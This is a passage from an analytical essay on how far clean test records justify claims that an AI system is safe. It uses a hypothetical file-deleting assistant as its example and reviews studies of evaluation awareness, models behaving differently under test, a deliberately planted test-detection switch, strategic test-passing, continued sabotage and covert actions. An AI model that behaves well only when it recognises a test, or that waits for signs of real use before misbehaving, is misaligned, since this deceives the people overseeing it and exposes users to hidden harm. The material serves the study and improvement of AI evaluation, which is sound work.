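Importance sampling needs the exact probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs, and building an altered copy of this kind requires the model's weights. An outside tester usually has neither. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the replies.

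It breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. Suppose testers want to know how often a model writes absurdly long replies. They send 100 random prompts and keep the ten that produce the longest replies. By making small changes to these ten, they generate a new set of 100 prompts whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest of the ten. They again keep the top ten, and continue until some of the replies pass the length they are worried about. If they have selected the top tenth three times, and 20 of the final 100 replies are long enough, the estimate is

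0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000, from roughly 400 replies. The procedure searches for failures, as a red team does, but keeps account of how unusual the prompts have become.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for overlong and repetitive replies, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for overlong replies only. They found such behaviour in every model and could estimate its probability with as few as 200 evaluations.

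The random prompts do not come from users, though. The method uses a separate language model to turn random numbers into strings of words, and the results vary a lot with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

The method also needs a failure that can be measured in degrees, as reply length can. The file assistant either deletes a file or leaves it alone, so 100 tasks without a deletion would have no "top ten". The testers would have to score near misses, for example by whether the assistant listed the file for deletion before asking for confirmation. The procedure would tend to miss any deletions that happen without such warning signs.

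### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to predict failures across many more queries than they test. A query that has not yet produced a bad answer still has some probability of doing so, which they call its elicitation probability. The queries with the highest elicitation probabilities account for much of the risk, and the highest one is usually higher in a larger set. The forecast therefore depends on how fast that maximum rises as the number of queries grows.

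They answer it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. First they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a given value falls linearly as that value rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

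On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-worst query has a 10⁻⁸ probability of producing the bad answer and the worst has a 10⁻⁶ probability. The tenth-worst roughly marks the top one in 100 and the worst the top one in 1,000, so a tenfold step shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from −8 to −6. The next three steps shrink it to −4.5, −3.4 and −2.5. The worst of a million queries should therefore produce the bad answer about once in 340 attempts, although a test of the original 1,000 queries would probably not produce it even once.

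Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Anthropic models, using queries that sought dangerous information. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a test of 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

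Across all the test sizes, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Since 72 per cent of them were within a factor of ten, the other 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A company that makes one forecast before a release can't tell which group that forecast belongs to. Jones and colleagues leave adding a margin of uncertainty to each forecast for later work.

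In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would give one particular answer word for word, which researchers can calculate without running the model thousands of times. But users could get the same information from an answer worded differently. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly on 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

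Angell and colleagues later replaced the fixed answer with their own estimates of how likely each query was to produce any harmful answer. They used 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst results among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were accurate. The task was easier than it sounds because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and, since the split was random, nearly every request in the second group was a rewording of one in the first.

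Jones and colleagues' extrapolation assumes that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test. They did not study users who adapt their queries to the model's replies, and such users could reach the worst queries much sooner than forecast. The forecasts also covered at most 900 times as many queries as the test. A company that used 3,000 test tasks to forecast a year of use at a million tasks a day would be extrapolating more than a hundred times further.

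Even with the right queries, the line has to stay straight beyond the last test result. This is plausible if the worst queries in use are more extreme versions of the worst ones in the test. It fails for a fault that has no milder signs in other queries. Suppose the file assistant always wipes a folder whose name contains a rare character, which appears in one task in 50,000, and handles every other folder almost perfectly. A test of 900 tasks would have only a 2 per cent chance of including such a folder. Without one, the ten highest elicitation probabilities would all be tiny, and extending the line through them would suggest that the product was safe, while customers would lose about 20 folders a day.

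## When behaviour under test may differ from behaviour in use

A test of 900 tasks will probably miss the folder with the rare character, but enough further tasks from the same source would find it. More tasks don't help if customers use the assistant in ways the test never covers, or if the assistant behaves better in tests than in use. This is a problem for both refutation and confirmation, because both rely on tested cases to represent untested ones.

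### The link between test and use

Suppose the assistant wipes any folder on a network drive. Only one test task in a million involves a network drive, but 99 per cent of customers' tasks do. The assistant then has a 99.7 per cent chance of completing 3,000 test tasks without a deletion, but it will delete files in 99 per cent of customers' tasks. The upper limit of one in 1,000 is still correct for tasks drawn the way the testers drew them. Kaur makes the general point that a clean record on one set of inputs puts no limit on the failure rate on another set unless some assumption links the two. Popper's standard has the same weakness, since testers who never thought of network drives have not tried to refute the claim for tasks that involve them.

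The assumption can be fairly modest. Suppose the company can show that no kind of task is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, and that the assistant handles any task the same way in both. The failure rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so 3,000 clean trials give a limit of about one in 100. With the network drives, the multiplier is 990,000, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless.

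Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users sent to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, whether similarity was measured by shared words (0.18 versus 0.057) or by meaning (0.19 versus 0.055).

This shows that the test prompts cover a narrow range, but it is weaker evidence of a gap between testing and real use than it looks. Real queries are so varied that they may not resemble one another much either. By Kaur's other measures, the two sets of test prompts are about as far from each other as from real use. The real queries also come from ordinary users, while the test prompts imitate attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Similarly worded prompts may also have different failure rates.

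Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, examine tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. People who rely on such tests assume that the answers carry over to the model's behaviour once a surrounding program, called a scaffold, feeds it information and carries out its actions. They also assume that its behaviour carries over from some real situations to others. In one example, a model has to decide whether to copy itself to escape replacement. A questionnaire sets out that choice in a few sentences, but in actual use the model would have to infer it from an email about a software update, mixed in with lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that it is still an open question whether the answers carry over. The file assistant's testers avoid part of the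 problem because they let it act on files instead of asking what it would do.

### "Well behaved if tested"

The assistant might handle tasks differently in a test, even if the test tasks match the customers' tasks exactly. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to exclude this kind of hypothesis by observation. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody has examined it by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

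The counterpart hypothesis for the file assistant is "it leaves files alone when tested, and otherwise deletes them freely". All 3,000 clean trials were tests, so they fit this hypothesis as well as they fit "it leaves files alone".

Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue", as most people would say, depends on the language. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (green and blue exchanged) would need to mention a date to define "green". Goodman preferred "green" for its entrenchment, meaning people's long record of using it in successful predictions. W. V. Quine thought that green things form a natural kind and grue things do not. In 1975 Frank Jackson pointed out that people know looking at emeralds does not affect their colour. The examined emeralds would have been green even if nobody had examined them, but they would not have been grue.

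These answers work for emeralds but much less well for software. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists products that behaved differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, and some smartphones run faster during well-known benchmarks. "Well behaved if tested" therefore also has a record of fitting real products. Jackson's answer requires knowing that the assistant would also have left the files alone if a customer had made the same request, which is the point in dispute.

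Training can widen the gap between behaviour under test and behaviour in use, because engineers keep the versions that pass the tests. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers wanted to prevent fast replication but checked the rate only in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others, although nobody designed this behaviour and the organisms did not plan it.

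Selecting an assistant only on its test results does not distinguish one that is always careful from one that is careful only in tests, and it can favour the one that is careful only in tests. Suppose engineers reward the assistant for freeing disk space quickly in everyday exercises, where nobody checks for authorisation, and for caution in safety exercises. An assistant that is careful only in what looks like a safety exercise will earn full reward in both. Anyone who prefers the simpler hypothesis, that the assistant is always careful, must then argue that training tends to produce simple rules and that "be careful" is simpler for the model to learn than "be careful in tests".

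### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro turned this problem into a theorem, which has three assumptions.

1. The testers observe behaviour in a finite set of interactions.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some on which the system's behaviour depends on a signal related to whether it is in a test.
3. Two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every interaction the test can produce, and different behaviour in others.

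The theorem concludes that no test of this kind can determine which of the two hypotheses is true. To prove it, Santos-Grueiro writes out the probability of a test record under a hypothesis θ, where z is the signal the system receives:

P(record | θ) = Σ P(z | test) × Π P(inputᵢ | earlier exchanges) × P(replyᵢ | earlier exchanges, inputᵢ, z, θ)

The sum is over the possible signals (an integral if they vary continuously), and the product is over the exchanges in the record. The first two probabilities depend on the testers and are the same under both hypotheses. By the third assumption, so are the probabilities of the replies. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and no method of reading the records can tell which hypothesis is true better than guessing.

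The theorem's conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that the rival hypotheses agree on every test. If they do, tests cannot separate them. The theorem does not show that any actual system fits the second hypothesis, or that training is likely to produce one that does. It is also compatible with a prior preference for the plain hypothesis. The conclusion does not require a system that notices tests. The network drives, for example, would satisfy the third assumption if the testers had left them out completely. Santos-Grueiro says that the result does not make testing useless or imply that a system that passes is deceiving anyone.

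A second result is more informative, because it limits how far behaviour in the test and in use can differ:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

V is the largest difference between any action's probability in the test and its probability in use. I measures, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is being tested or used, if both are equally likely beforehand. If the observations reveal nothing, I is zero and the system must behave the same way in both.

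Suppose the assistant receives a cue that correctly indicates "test" or "use" 55 per cent of the time. I is then 0.005, so the failure rates in the test and in use can differ by up to ten percentage points. For the difference to stay below 0.1 percentage points, the cue could be right no more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

An assistant that can barely tell tests from real use could still do great damage. Suppose one real task in 1,000 contains something that never appears in a test, such as an invoice from a company that really exists. Given equal numbers of tests and real tasks, an assistant that guessed "test" unless it saw this sign would be right 50.05 per cent of the time, which hardly any experiment could distinguish from pure guessing. If it deleted a file whenever it saw the sign, it would have a perfect test record but, at a million real tasks a day, would delete about 1,000 files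 daily.

### A simulated grid and a small language model

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with simulated agents that must cross a grid containing lava. In the test, blue guard rails always mark the lava, while in use they appear only half the time. The first agent avoids lava everywhere, and the second takes a shortcut through it when the rails are missing. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48 per cent.

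Santos-Grueiro also trained a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to switch in this way. From about 1,500 examples, it learned to answer with the label "refuse" when an opening message said it was being evaluated, and with the label "comply" when the message said it was in use. With the opening messages used in training, it gave the right label every time, even for requests it had not seen.

The switch failed when Santos-Grueiro reworded the messages. Only 459 of the 2,880 answers (15.9 per cent) had the right label, though this figure combines two very different results.

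| Meaning of the reworded message | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is an evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| This is real use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Santos-Grueiro takes the drop from 100 to 15.9 per cent to mean that the model selected a different policy in about 84 per cent of cases. The table does not support this, since two-thirds of the answers contained no label. The model produced "comply" only once in 2,880 answers. It had learned to switch to its second mode of behaviour after one exact sentence, and almost no other wording triggered the switch. The experiment shows that a model can contain a hidden switch, and that testers who always use the same opening message will miss it. It doesn't show a model working out for itself that it is being tested.

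Santos-Grueiro also uses the experiment to answer the argument that training favours simple rules, pointing out that ordinary training with few examples was enough to produce the switch. People who rely on simplicity claim that a model rewarded only for good behaviour will not acquire such a switch by itself. The experiment did not test this claim, because its examples taught the switch directly.

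### Can models tell a test from real use?

Researchers have measured evaluation awareness mostly by showing a model the record of a conversation and asking whether it comes from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 models, with 413 records from tests and 333 from real use. It scored each model by how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

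Every judge found records produced by Anthropic's Claude models more like real use, whatever the task, so a careless mix of records in such a measurement can change the ranking of the models. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, assuming it answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to remove the cues that let a model recognise a test. Souly and colleagues built a simulated workplace that copies the tools and message formats of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The simulation used the same ordinary tasks that the institute's staff had given the real product. Models asked to pick out the simulated session did little better than guessing, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. Models picked out the simulation much more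 often when the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and their explanations mentioned the high stakes.

The institute later ran 297 such scenarios on four newer models, including early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage, but also that all the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. Finding no sabotage is therefore some evidence about how these models behave in situations they could recognise as tests, and the institute says it cannot rule out that they behave differently elsewhere.

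A model that can tell, when asked, whether it is being tested may never raise the question during a task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether the model recognised the test while working. Researchers therefore also count how often models mention tests unprompted. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36 per cent of cases when it could reason first, and the preview of Opus 4.5 in 17 per cent.

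A drop like this could mean that the newer model suspects less or that it writes less about its suspicions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 94 per cent of each model's answers contained no hint that it was in a test, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers contained one. In the two models they could check, the signal was present before the final stages of training and became clearer when developers trained the models on example answers.

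### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, sent models 313 harmful requests disguised as role-play. They compared how often the models answered safely with and without an opening message saying that this was a formal safety evaluation.

| Model | Safe answers without the message | Safe answers with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% |
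| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 10% |

A message about a safety evaluation also hints fairly plainly that the model should be careful, so these differences probably exaggerate the effect of a model merely guessing that it is being tested. In another condition, where DeepSeek-R1 had records of earlier tests in its memory, its reasoning mentioned evaluation in 92 per cent of cases, but it gave a safe answer in only 7 per cent.

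Other evidence points to smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1 per cent in how often they complied with requests, and another in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that a formatting tag common in alignment tests changed behaviour only slightly. Whether a small effect matters depends on the claim. A difference of just under 1 per cent is nearly ten times the failure rate of one in 1,000 that the file assistant's testers hope to have ruled out.

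The most direct evidence comes from steering, which means changing the internal signal while the model is running. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from mentioning tests, the model took misaligned actions more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly reports that removing a model's reasoning about tests could increase its covert actions. At least for these models and scenarios, part of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

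*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured. A company that reports "low evaluation awareness" may mean that its model cannot recognise tests, that it rarely mentions them, or that recognising them does not change what it does. Only the last would justify applying test results to real use, and it is the hardest to measure. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

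### The tested system as a player

Kovařík and colleagues argue that testers should design tests as if the system might be choosing its behaviour to pass. Their argument requires only that a system behaves as if it reasoned strategically, as Volkswagen's software did. They don't claim that AI systems have desires or understanding.

In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes code with a security hole. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant never writes such code on purpose. A misaligned assistant gains one point for each security hole it delivers to a customer, and nothing for sound code or if it isn't released. The first three rows of the table are cases the paper discusses, and the last applies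 the same payoffs to a case with a rare sign of real use.

| The misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Security holes if it passes | Probability that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at a fixed rate of 1 per cent | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |
| Cannot tell tests from use, and chooses the best failure rate | 37% | 10 | 27% |
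| Sees a sure sign of real use in one use in 100 | 100% | 100 | 50% |

The first row is the usual calculation, which treats the failure rate as fixed. If the assistant recognises every test, passing doesn't change the odds. If it can't tell tests from use, it does best by failing about once in 1,000 tasks, because a higher rate would get it caught and a lower one would miss chances to fail in use. Doubling the number of tests would halve the harm, but the assistant would lower its failure rate and still pass 37 per cent of the time. If it also gained even slightly more than a thousandth of a point from each ordinary task, it would do best by never failing.

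In the last row, the assistant behaves perfectly until it sees the sign. This plan is best if the sign appears in more than about one in 1,000 uses. With 10,000 tests, one in 10,000 would be enough, so adding tests can make waiting more attractive without making the assistant easier to catch. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the result changes when the signs appear in tests but hardly ever in use. The assistant may then treat the absence of a sign as its best opportunity to misbehave, and more tests give the company more chances to catch it.

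Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking such models literally, and they discuss several opposing views. Some people would wait for stronger evidence that AI systems scheme. Kovařík and colleagues answer that successful scheming might not leave such evidence, and that countermeasures take time to develop. Others expect that companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or to detect scheming inside the model. Kovařík and colleagues regard this as speculation about future methods, and add that an advanced system might learn to mislead internal checks too. A third group thinks testing will fail for far more capable systems, so work on better tests creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues find the evidence for this inconclusive.

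Their argument is strongest as advice on how to design tests. A company that assumes a system is strategic when it is simple wastes some effort, but assuming that a strategic system is simple can make a clean test record worthless. The advice doesn't establish how probable strategic behaviour is, and the table's figures of 27 and 50 per cent depend on starting from even odds.

### Evidence from an earlier version

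Companies often update a system after testing it, which creates another gap between test and use. HP printers accepted other manufacturers' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a software update. According to Kovařík and colleagues, the change took effect only several months after the update, so even someone who tested a printer straight after updating it would have found nothing wrong.

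Suppose the file assistant's old version has completed three million real tasks without an unauthorised deletion, and the company then retrains it. The new version's failure rate is at most the old rate plus the share of tasks on which only the new version fails. From the old record, the old rate is at most one in a million. Testers then run the new version on 3,000 of the old tasks and see no unauthorised deletions, so the share of new failures is at most one in 1,000. The two limits add up to just over one in 1,000. The 3,000 tests alone would give a limit of one in 1,000, so the old record does not improve it.

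The old trials keep their full value only if the company can show that the change cannot cause new deletions. For example, it might add a final check that can only block delete commands. Every task that was clean without the check would be clean with it, as long as the assistant doesn't respond to a blocked command by trying another way. Nobody can make this kind of argument for retraining, because it may alter the model's behaviour on any task.

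A Bayesian can treat the old version's record as partial evidence about the new one. Suppose the record shows that the old version failed in no more than one task in 10,000, and that eight earlier updates did no harm. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 9/10 that the ninth will be harmless. If the new version completes 3,000 trials without failure, the conservative calculation with a starting belief of 0.9 gives a probability of at least 0.993 that it fails in fewer than one task in 1,000, up from 0.978 with a starting belief of 0.75. This increase assumes that the ninth update resembles the other eight.

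UK AISI's results give reason to doubt that assumption for large updates. The institute placed models partway through tasks in which sabotage had already begun. Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage 3 per cent of the time, its successor Opus 4.7 never did, and Mythos Preview, tested in the same round, continued it 7 per cent of the time. Opus 4.5 Preview frequently refused to help with safety research, while Opus 4.7 almost never did. Most of these changes were improvements, but the rates measured for one version would have been wrong for the next.

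Retraining a model to remove a fault may also teach it to recognise tests, which makes a retest harder to interpret. OpenAI trained its models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases in o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. OpenAI warns that the models may also have become better at recognising evaluations, which could account for part of the fall. The retest shows that the models behave better in such tests, but to claim the same improvement in use, OpenAI would need evidence that their behaviour does not depend on recognising a test.

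Failures in an old version are still useful after an update, because they tell testers what to try first.

### Restoring the link

The most obvious remedy is for the company to check a random sample of customers' real tasks for unauthorised deletions, so that it no longer has to assume the system behaves the same way in tests and in use. The sample can again support a claim about the failure rate, for the version and period it covers. Any failure in the sample also refutes the claim that the system never makes unauthorised deletions. But customers have already suffered the failures by the time the company finds them, and next month's customers may set different tasks.

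Before release, a company can test a model by imitating real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* recommends this for estimating how often a new model will misbehave, and recommends keeping traditional tests for rare and extreme situations. One method is to take real conversations, remove the last reply and have the new model write it. The user's messages are then genuine, but the earlier replies are still in the older model's style. Li and colleagues found that this style still affected whether a conversation looked like a test after they had replaced the last nine messages. Work on files is harder to replay than conversations, because the folder has to respond to whatever the new model does.

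More realistic tests, such as UK AISI's simulated workplace, can again support claims about how often a behaviour occurs on ordinary tasks, because models could barely tell the simulation from real sessions. Such an experiment could not, however, have detected a distinguishing sign that appears in only one real task in 1,000. In sabotage and other high-stakes scenarios, the task itself may reveal that it is a test. Souly and colleagues argue that this is harmless if the same tasks also occur in use, since the model would be equally suspicious there. A company can also limit the system in use to the kinds of task it has tested, as Kovařík and colleagues suggest.

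Neither remedy supports a claim that the assistant behaves well because it is aligned with its developers' intentions. Santos-Grueiro argues that evidence from inside the model can help. Two hypotheses that predict the same replies may predict different internal signals, so observing those signals can change the odds between them. The obvious way to check the hypothesis "well behaved if tested" is to suppress the internal signal for "test" and see whether the assistant starts deleting files.

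This experiment needs a positive control, to show that suppressing the signal would expose such an assistant. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add certain notes to its computer code in evaluations but not in use. Steering it towards "use" made it add fewer, so the method works on at least one deliberately planted fault. Steering too strongly can also damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues did so, one of their models returned empty answers, and an assistant in that state would delete nothing whatever its aims were. If the file assistant still leaves files alone under moderate steering, while otherwise working normally, the company has evidence against one rival explanation, but not against the possibility that the assistant is waiting for a sign the researchers did not know to look for.

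## Deciding what may be asserted and acted on

Tests cannot remove every doubt about the file assistant, so someone has to decide whether to release it while doubts remain. Managers can cite the same 3,000 clean trials but start from different presumptions. Those who say "we failed to show that it is unsafe" presume that the assistant is safe until evidence refutes this, while those who say "we showed that it is safe enough" presumed that it was not until they found evidence that it was.

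### The burden of proof

Suppose "safe enough" means fewer than one failure in 1,000 tasks. The managers give up their presumption only if results like theirs would occur at most 5 per cent of the time when it was true.

| Result | Presuming the assistant is safe enough | Presuming it is not |
|---|---|---|
| No trials at all | Release | Refuse |
| 300 trials, no failures | Release | Refuse |
| 3,000 trials, no failures | Release | Release |
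| 3,000 trials, one to six failures | Release | Refuse |
| 3,000 trials, seven or more failures | Refuse | Refuse |

One to six failures in 3,000 trials are compatible with failure rates on both sides of the limit, so the presumption decides what happens.

If an AI system is presumed safe until tests refute it, the company that makes it is more likely to keep that presumption by testing less. Suppose its assistant fails once in 200 tasks on average, five times the permitted rate. In 3,000 trials, seven failures would refute the presumption, and the assistant has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing. In 300 trials, two failures would refute it, and the chance of passing is 56 per cent. In 30 trials, the chance is 86 per cent.

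The opposite presumption can also lead to error. An assistant that fails only once in 10,000 tasks has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, and the managers would then refuse to release a good product. The company can reduce this risk by planning a longer test that allows one failure. With 4,740 trials, this assistant passes 92 per cent of the time, while one that fails once in 1,000 tasks still passes only 5 per cent of the time.

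Popper's standard does not settle who bears the burden of proof, because people can try to refute either a claim that a system is safe or a claim that it is unsafe. The company can hold "it never deletes without authorisation" until somebody finds an unauthorised deletion. A regulator can instead start from "it fails at least once in 1,000 tasks" and require the company to refute that. A physicist who holds a false conjecture while testing it usually harms nobody, but a company that does the same can harm its customers. That seems a good reason to put the burden on the company, at least when deletions are permanent.

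### How much evidence a decision needs

The 5 per cent standard is only a convention. The consequences of the two possible mistakes are a better guide to how much evidence to demand.

Let p be the probability that the assistant is too unreliable to release. Releasing it then costs, on average, p times the cost of a wrong release. Holding it back costs 1 − p times the cost of a needless delay. Release is the better choice if

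(1 − p)/p > cost of a wrong release / cost of a needless delay

The left-hand side is the posterior odds that the assistant is reliable enough. Since these are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the evidence has to supply a likelihood ratio of at least

(cost of a wrong release / cost of a needless delay) / prior odds

Suppose a wrong release does 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, and the assistant is initially as likely to be reliable as unreliable. The evidence must then shift the odds by a factor of 100 in favour of reliability to justify release. If an unreliable assistant fails once in 1,000 tasks and a reliable one half as often, 3,000 clean trials shift the odds by a factor of only about 4.5. That leaves an 18 per cent chance that the assistant is unreliable, and releasing it would do, on average, 22 times as much harm as waiting. The company would need about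 9,200 clean trials to reach a factor of 100. The assistant does that many tasks in 13 minutes of ordinary use, so if a program can check the results, the company has little reason to stop at 3,000.

| Wrong release costs, compared with a delay | Prior odds that the assistant is reliable | Factor needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much | 10 to 1 | 10 | 4,600 |
| 100 times as much | Even | 100 | 9,200 |
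| 100 times as much | 1 to 4 | 400 | 12,000 |
| 4 times as much | Even | 4 | 2,800 |

The last row might describe a company with good backups, where 3,000 trials are enough because a mistake would be easy to fix. Making failures easier to fix can therefore help justify a decision to act as much as running several thousand more tests.

An assistant that fails once in 1,000 tasks does only about twice as much damage as one that fails once in 2,000, so the cost ratio of 100 in this calculation makes sense only if something important, such as a contract, depends on the exact limit. Otherwise it is more natural to compare benefits and losses per task. If each completed task saves a customer 5p and each deletion costs £100, the assistant is worth using as long as its failure rate, averaged over the remaining uncertainty, is below 0.05/100, or one in 2,000. On Laplace's assumption, the average after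 3,000 trials without a failure is one in 3,002, so releasing the assistant would be worthwhile. It would not be worthwhile if each deletion cost £200, because the limit would then be one in 4,000.

Both calculations need a prior. A regulator who doesn't want to use one can treat the upper confidence limit as the true rate. If that limit is one in 1,000, deletions would cost 10p per task and the regulator would refuse, which protects customers but may keep a useful product from them. Salmon's objection applies here, because Popper's degree of corroboration can't replace the probability in these formulas.

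### Safety cases that remove doubts

A release usually depends on several tests and on claims that no single test covers, such as that the backups work. A safety case combines these in one argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to a British committee on safety at work in the 1970s. The committee found that detailed rules led companies to comply without thinking, and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain began requiring operators to assess the hazards themselves, choose suitable controls and document this work in a safety case. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, who has an incentive to collect only favourable evidence.

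John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed building the argument from doubts instead. In their method, engineers list reasons why a claim might be unjustified, then eliminate them one at a time. They presented the method in *Eliminative Induction* and later renamed it eliminative argumentation. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt", so confidence grows as engineers eliminate doubts.

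Engineers call these doubts defeaters, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false. If the claim is that the file assistant fails in fewer than one task in 1,000, one rebutting defeater is that it may treat "the disk is full" as permission to delete. The company can try to remove this doubt with a directed search. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for example that the checking program may be reading an old list of files. Testers can delete some files themselves and see whether the program notices. An undercutting defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim. Even if all 3,000 trials were clean and the checking program was accurate, customers may use network drives that the test left out, and more trials of the same kind won't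 remove that doubt.

Like Popper's approach, the method examines how a claim could be wrong, but he would have rejected its conclusion. If removing doubts gives people more confidence that the assistant will behave well in future, the argument is inductive, as the name "eliminative induction" suggests. Engineers can also remove only the doubts they have thought of, a problem that Popper's bold conjectures do not face. In related work, Goodenough and his colleagues write seven removed doubts out of ten as 7|10, and stress that this is not a probability of 0.7. If the engineers discover an eleventh doubt, the figure becomes 7|11. A team that thinks harder about what could go wrong may therefore look less confident than a careless team that listed three doubts and removed them all.

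BlackBerry QNX makes operating systems for cars and other products in which failures can be dangerous. It asks its engineers to argue that the system is *unsafe*, because people tend to find evidence for whatever they are trying to prove. The company's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that the method changed how its engineers worked. This is a vendor's account of its own practice and doesn't show that the resulting systems failed less often.

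Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method has a stricter rule about open doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI, treats a claim as unsupported until the team has either refuted each potential defeater or knowingly accepted it as a residual doubt. Any claim that depends on an unsupported one is also unsupported. If nobody has checked whether the program that looks for deletions works, the company may not claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 or that the product is safe, however many clean trials it has. Any probability assigned to those claims is meaningless until the team refutes or accepts the doubt.

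This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but critics could block any release by raising new doubts faster than the team can deal with them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* acknowledges that developers work under time pressure and proposes a way to decide which doubts to resolve first. The team can also openly accept a doubt it hasn't resolved, so that a regulator at least knows about it.

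### Numbers for a whole argument

Other engineers want to attach a probability to each part of a safety case and calculate one for the conclusion. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve proposals for doing this. Five used networks of conditional probabilities, six used theories that distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim, and one used a weighted average.

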